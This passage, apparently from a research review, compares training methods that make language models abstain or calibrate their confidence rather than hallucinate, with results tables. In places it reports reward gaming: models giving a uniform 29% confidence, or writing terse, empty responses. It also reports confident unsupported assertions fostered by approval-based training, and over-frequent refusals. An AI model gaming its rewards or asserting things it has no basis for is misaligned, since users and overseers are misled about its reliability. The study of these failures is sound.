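A weakness of this reward is that it can't teach a model when to abstain unless the model already abstains occasionally. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, one right and three wrong. The software compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. With a threshold of τ = 0.85, the right answer is ahead by 0.15 − (−0.85) = 1. With τ = 0.65, it is ahead by 0.35 − (−0.65) = 1. The threshold cancels out, so it has no effect on what the model learns. If one of the four responses had been "IDK" and the rest wrong, "IDK" would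 have been ahead by 0.85 or 0.65, and the threshold would have made a difference.

In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues compared a reward of this kind with ordinary accuracy scoring. They trained three models each way and tested them on two sets of trivia questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. Training with the penalty gave better scores in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This supports the statistical account more directly than the evidence on invented citations, because the researchers changed the reward itself. However, the models mainly learned to stop guessing, and only one of the six scores from penalty training beat what a model would get by declining every question.

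In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at three thresholds and tested it at two others. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions it answered by only two percentage points. A model trained on the same questions with a fixed penalty responded just as weakly, so the experiment showed no sign that matching the reward to the stated threshold had taught the model to follow it.

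### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of rewarding the decision to abstain, a developer can ask for an answer along with a probability that it is right, and reward accurate probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score. If the model states a probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For a model whose true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

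p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average squared-error penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%.

A model can lower this penalty without learning which of its answers are right. If it is right 29% of the time overall and gives 29% as its confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but that figure doesn't help a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar result from training OLMo 3, a small open model, to state better probabilities. In two of three runs, the model gave 29% almost every time. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which learned to use 14 different values.

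Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, which leaves the answering model unchanged. They had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, marked all 8,000 against an answer key, and trained a second copy of the model to predict which were right. They adjusted the selector's probabilities using another 500 questions, then showed an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold. They compared the selector with a simpler filter, which uses the probability the original model gives when asked whether its answer is true, adjusted in the same way.

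| Per 100 trivia questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning at three thresholds | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Simple confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | **26.4** | **4.5** | 69.1 |

The selector removed nearly 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 19 right ones. Reinforcement learning lost more right answers and left more wrong ones, though its results varied a lot between runs. Some of the answers marked wrong were right. Terven and colleagues had a person check 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of case, and 40 that the answer key had rejected were correct.

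On a second set of questions, ones that search engine users had typed, 43% of the answers the selector let through were wrong by the same key. The selector did better than the simple filter but worse than declining every question. Its training on which trivia answers to trust apparently transferred poorly to other questions.

### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues want questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which helps only if models act on it. Moon tested whether they do, using 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%.

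Changing the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Some versions declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions.

One possible reason is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right, so Moon told them that chance. A model told that its answer has an 80% chance of being correct should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the average was 0.04. A few larger models did much better on this task, but they too hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions.

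The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Moon then trained OLMo 3 on examples of the right decision at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. Training on four thresholds instead of two fixed this, but abstention was still fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of the questions, and when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. The version trained on four thresholds had the same problem.

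Software outside the model can apply the threshold reliably by withholding any answer whose estimated probability is too low. That guarantees fewer answers at higher thresholds, but the estimates still have to be accurate. When Moon adjusted the estimates on trivia questions and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than declining every question. Terven and colleagues had the same difficulty with their second set of questions, so a developer probably needs answers marked right or wrong for the kind of question users will ask.

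### Rewards from retrieved documents

Answer keys exist only for questions that somebody has already answered. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages instead, in a method they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. They began with real requests that people had sent to chatbots, kept those that called for facts, and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, the model writes a response without seeing these pages. Software finds the passages most relevant to the response, and another language model looks for contradictions between the two. The reward r is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. Training then maximises the average of

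r − β × D

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β sets how much that costs.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a right answer, and a model trained on the reward alone could score perfectly by declining every question. The second term prevents this, because the original model rarely declined and a model that always did would have a large D. The way to earn more reward with the least increase in D is to replace only the answers most likely to be wrong. When β was too small, the model instead earned reward by writing very brief, uninformative responses.

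Before and after this training, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without search on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and rounded.

| Per 100 questions | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 18 | 49 | 44 |
| Wrong | 71 | 27 | 50 | 28 |
| Declined | 8 | 55 | 1 | 28 |

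After training, the model declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions, mostly ones it would have answered wrongly. It lost about one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA it lost one right answer for every five wrong ones, probably because a guess among a few options is often right. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to answer every question, it was as accurate as before on both tests, so the training had not removed any knowledge. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

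Under this reward, a claim counts as true if the retrieved passages don't contradict it. If a model invented a birthday for Adam Kalai and none of the stored pages mentioned the real date, it would receive the full reward. It would also receive no reward for a true statement if the pages all repeated a myth that contradicted it. Even so, this training links the model to facts that other people have checked, and the effect remains when the model no longer has the documents.

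### Approval and the polite liar

Training by human feedback judges answers by what people prefer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that this training is the main reason models speak confidently about things they have no information on. For example, a chatbot that can't see any shipping records might tell a customer that a package should arrive within three to five business days.

DeVilling argues that people comparing two answers tend to choose the fuller, more confident one and mark down admissions of ignorance. Training then pushes the model towards answers that sound knowledgeable, whether or not it has the knowledge. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A bullshitter wants to make the right impression and doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Despite the paper's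 title, DeVilling is therefore accusing models of indifference to truth rather than lying.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded Qwen3-8B for general quality, as judged by another language model. The share of false claims in its biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one case, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. People who judge responses without looking things up could easily make the same mistake.

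The strong version of the argument, that truth makes no difference to the reward, is harder to defend because judges notice some errors and can be told to look for them. Models with only pretraining also produce falsehoods, so training models to win judges' approval can't be the original source of the problem, although it may make the falsehoods sound more confident.

Moon's results suggest more limited damage. In all four model families, preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. But a single overall adjustment to the probabilities removed most of the increase, and the models' probabilities still distinguished better answers from worse ones about as well as before. A model indifferent to truth would have lost that ability. Gemini 4 Argon also shows that a commercial developer can produce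 a model that often declines to answer, whatever its users would prefer.

DeVilling also objects that even a well-calibrated model can mislead readers by how it words its answers. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, a reader who believes every answer will be misled 15 times. DeVilling would have the model state an answer plainly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualification when it is between 60% and 80%, and begin with its uncertainty when it is below 60%.

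Rewarding cautious language could backfire, though. *Saying More Than They Know* compared essays by four recent models with essays by people, and found that the models used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant but point to no evidence. A qualification is useful only if it appears more often on false claims than on true ones.

### A model's own consistency

A developer without an answer key, documents or judges can use agreement among the model's own outputs. Internal Coherence Maximization, for example, trains a model on the labels that best predict one another. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a related check that decides whether to show an answer. It combines agreement among three answers (A), stability when the question is reworded (P) and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text (C), and blocks the answer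 if

1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The check worked on most questions but let through 70% of the answers when two supplied sources contradicted each other and the model should have abstained. In these cases, the model had answered consistently from one source. With A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, about the lowest values among these cases, the formula gives 0.54, just under the limit. When simply told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o did so in all these cases but also wrongly declined one question in ten. The test had only ten questions of each kind and used models from 2024 or earlier.

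| Training signal | What counts as true | A falsehood that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining, or for calibrated confidence | A match with a stored answer | An error in the answer key |
| Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward | No contradiction in the retrieved pages | A claim the pages don't mention |
| Human feedback | What the judge prefers | A convincing claim the judge doesn't check |
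| The model's own consistency | Agreement with its other answers | A mistake it makes every time |

An answer key or a web page is useful as a standard because somebody once looked, measured or counted. A judge connects a claim to the facts only by checking it or already knowing the answer. Consistency adds no new connection to the facts, and relies entirely on those that reached the model through its training text. Honesty training therefore seems to need grounding only in the modest sense that somebody, though not necessarily the model, had contact with the facts, as in the example of the witnesses and the number plate.

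### What each account recommends to a developer

A strict referentialist would advise a developer to give the model more contact with the things it describes, because honesty training adds no facts. Until the model has that contact, the referentialist would want it to decline questions about how something looks or sounds more readily than questions about dates. An externalist would focus on names. For example, a model asked about the Colorado River could say which of the eight rivers with that name it means, or ask the user which one they mean.

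An inferentialist would reward a model for having support for its claims and for matching the strength of each claim to the strength of its support. By this standard, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is too lenient, because a claim that nothing contradicts may also lack support. Chen and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of a response's claims that documents support. It reduced errors, but the model learned to fill its responses with safe generalities, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. A version that only counted contradicted claims had a similar fault, so the problem was probably scoring by percentages rather than requiring support. None of these studies tested an all-or-nothing reward that required support for every claim.

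On the statistical account, developers should penalize errors, both in training and in the tests used to choose between models. Terven and colleagues' comparison of rewards supports this. Moon's results also indicate that stating the penalty in the question isn't enough for small models, and that developers should check which questions a model declines as well as how many.

A developer could follow all of this advice at once. The accounts differ mainly over what to do first with a limited budget. For questions like those in AA-Omniscience, changing the reward has the best experimental support.

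### Honest mistakes and unsupported assertions

Suppose a reliable reference book misprints the heating value of coal coke as 28.0, and a model with search repeats the figure. The model is wrong, but it had a good reason for its claim, as Ana did when she looked at the apple under a hidden red bulb. An inferentialist willing to apply Brandom's terms to a model would say it was entitled to the claim. A second model has no information about coke and answers 28.0 because the number sounds plausible. A third guesses in the same way and happens to say 24.8, which is correct.

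AA-Omniscience would mark the first two models wrong and the third right, although the second and third behaved the same way. Over many questions, a penalty for errors still discourages guessing, since most guesses are wrong. But it also penalises the first model for relying on a good source, and enough such penalties could train a model to ignore reliable books.

The first model needs a corrected source, while the second and third need training to abstain. A developer can often tell them apart by removing the page from the search results and repeating the question several times. If the first model now abstains, its earlier answer was based on the page. A model that still answers, but with a different number each time, had no basis for its earlier answer.
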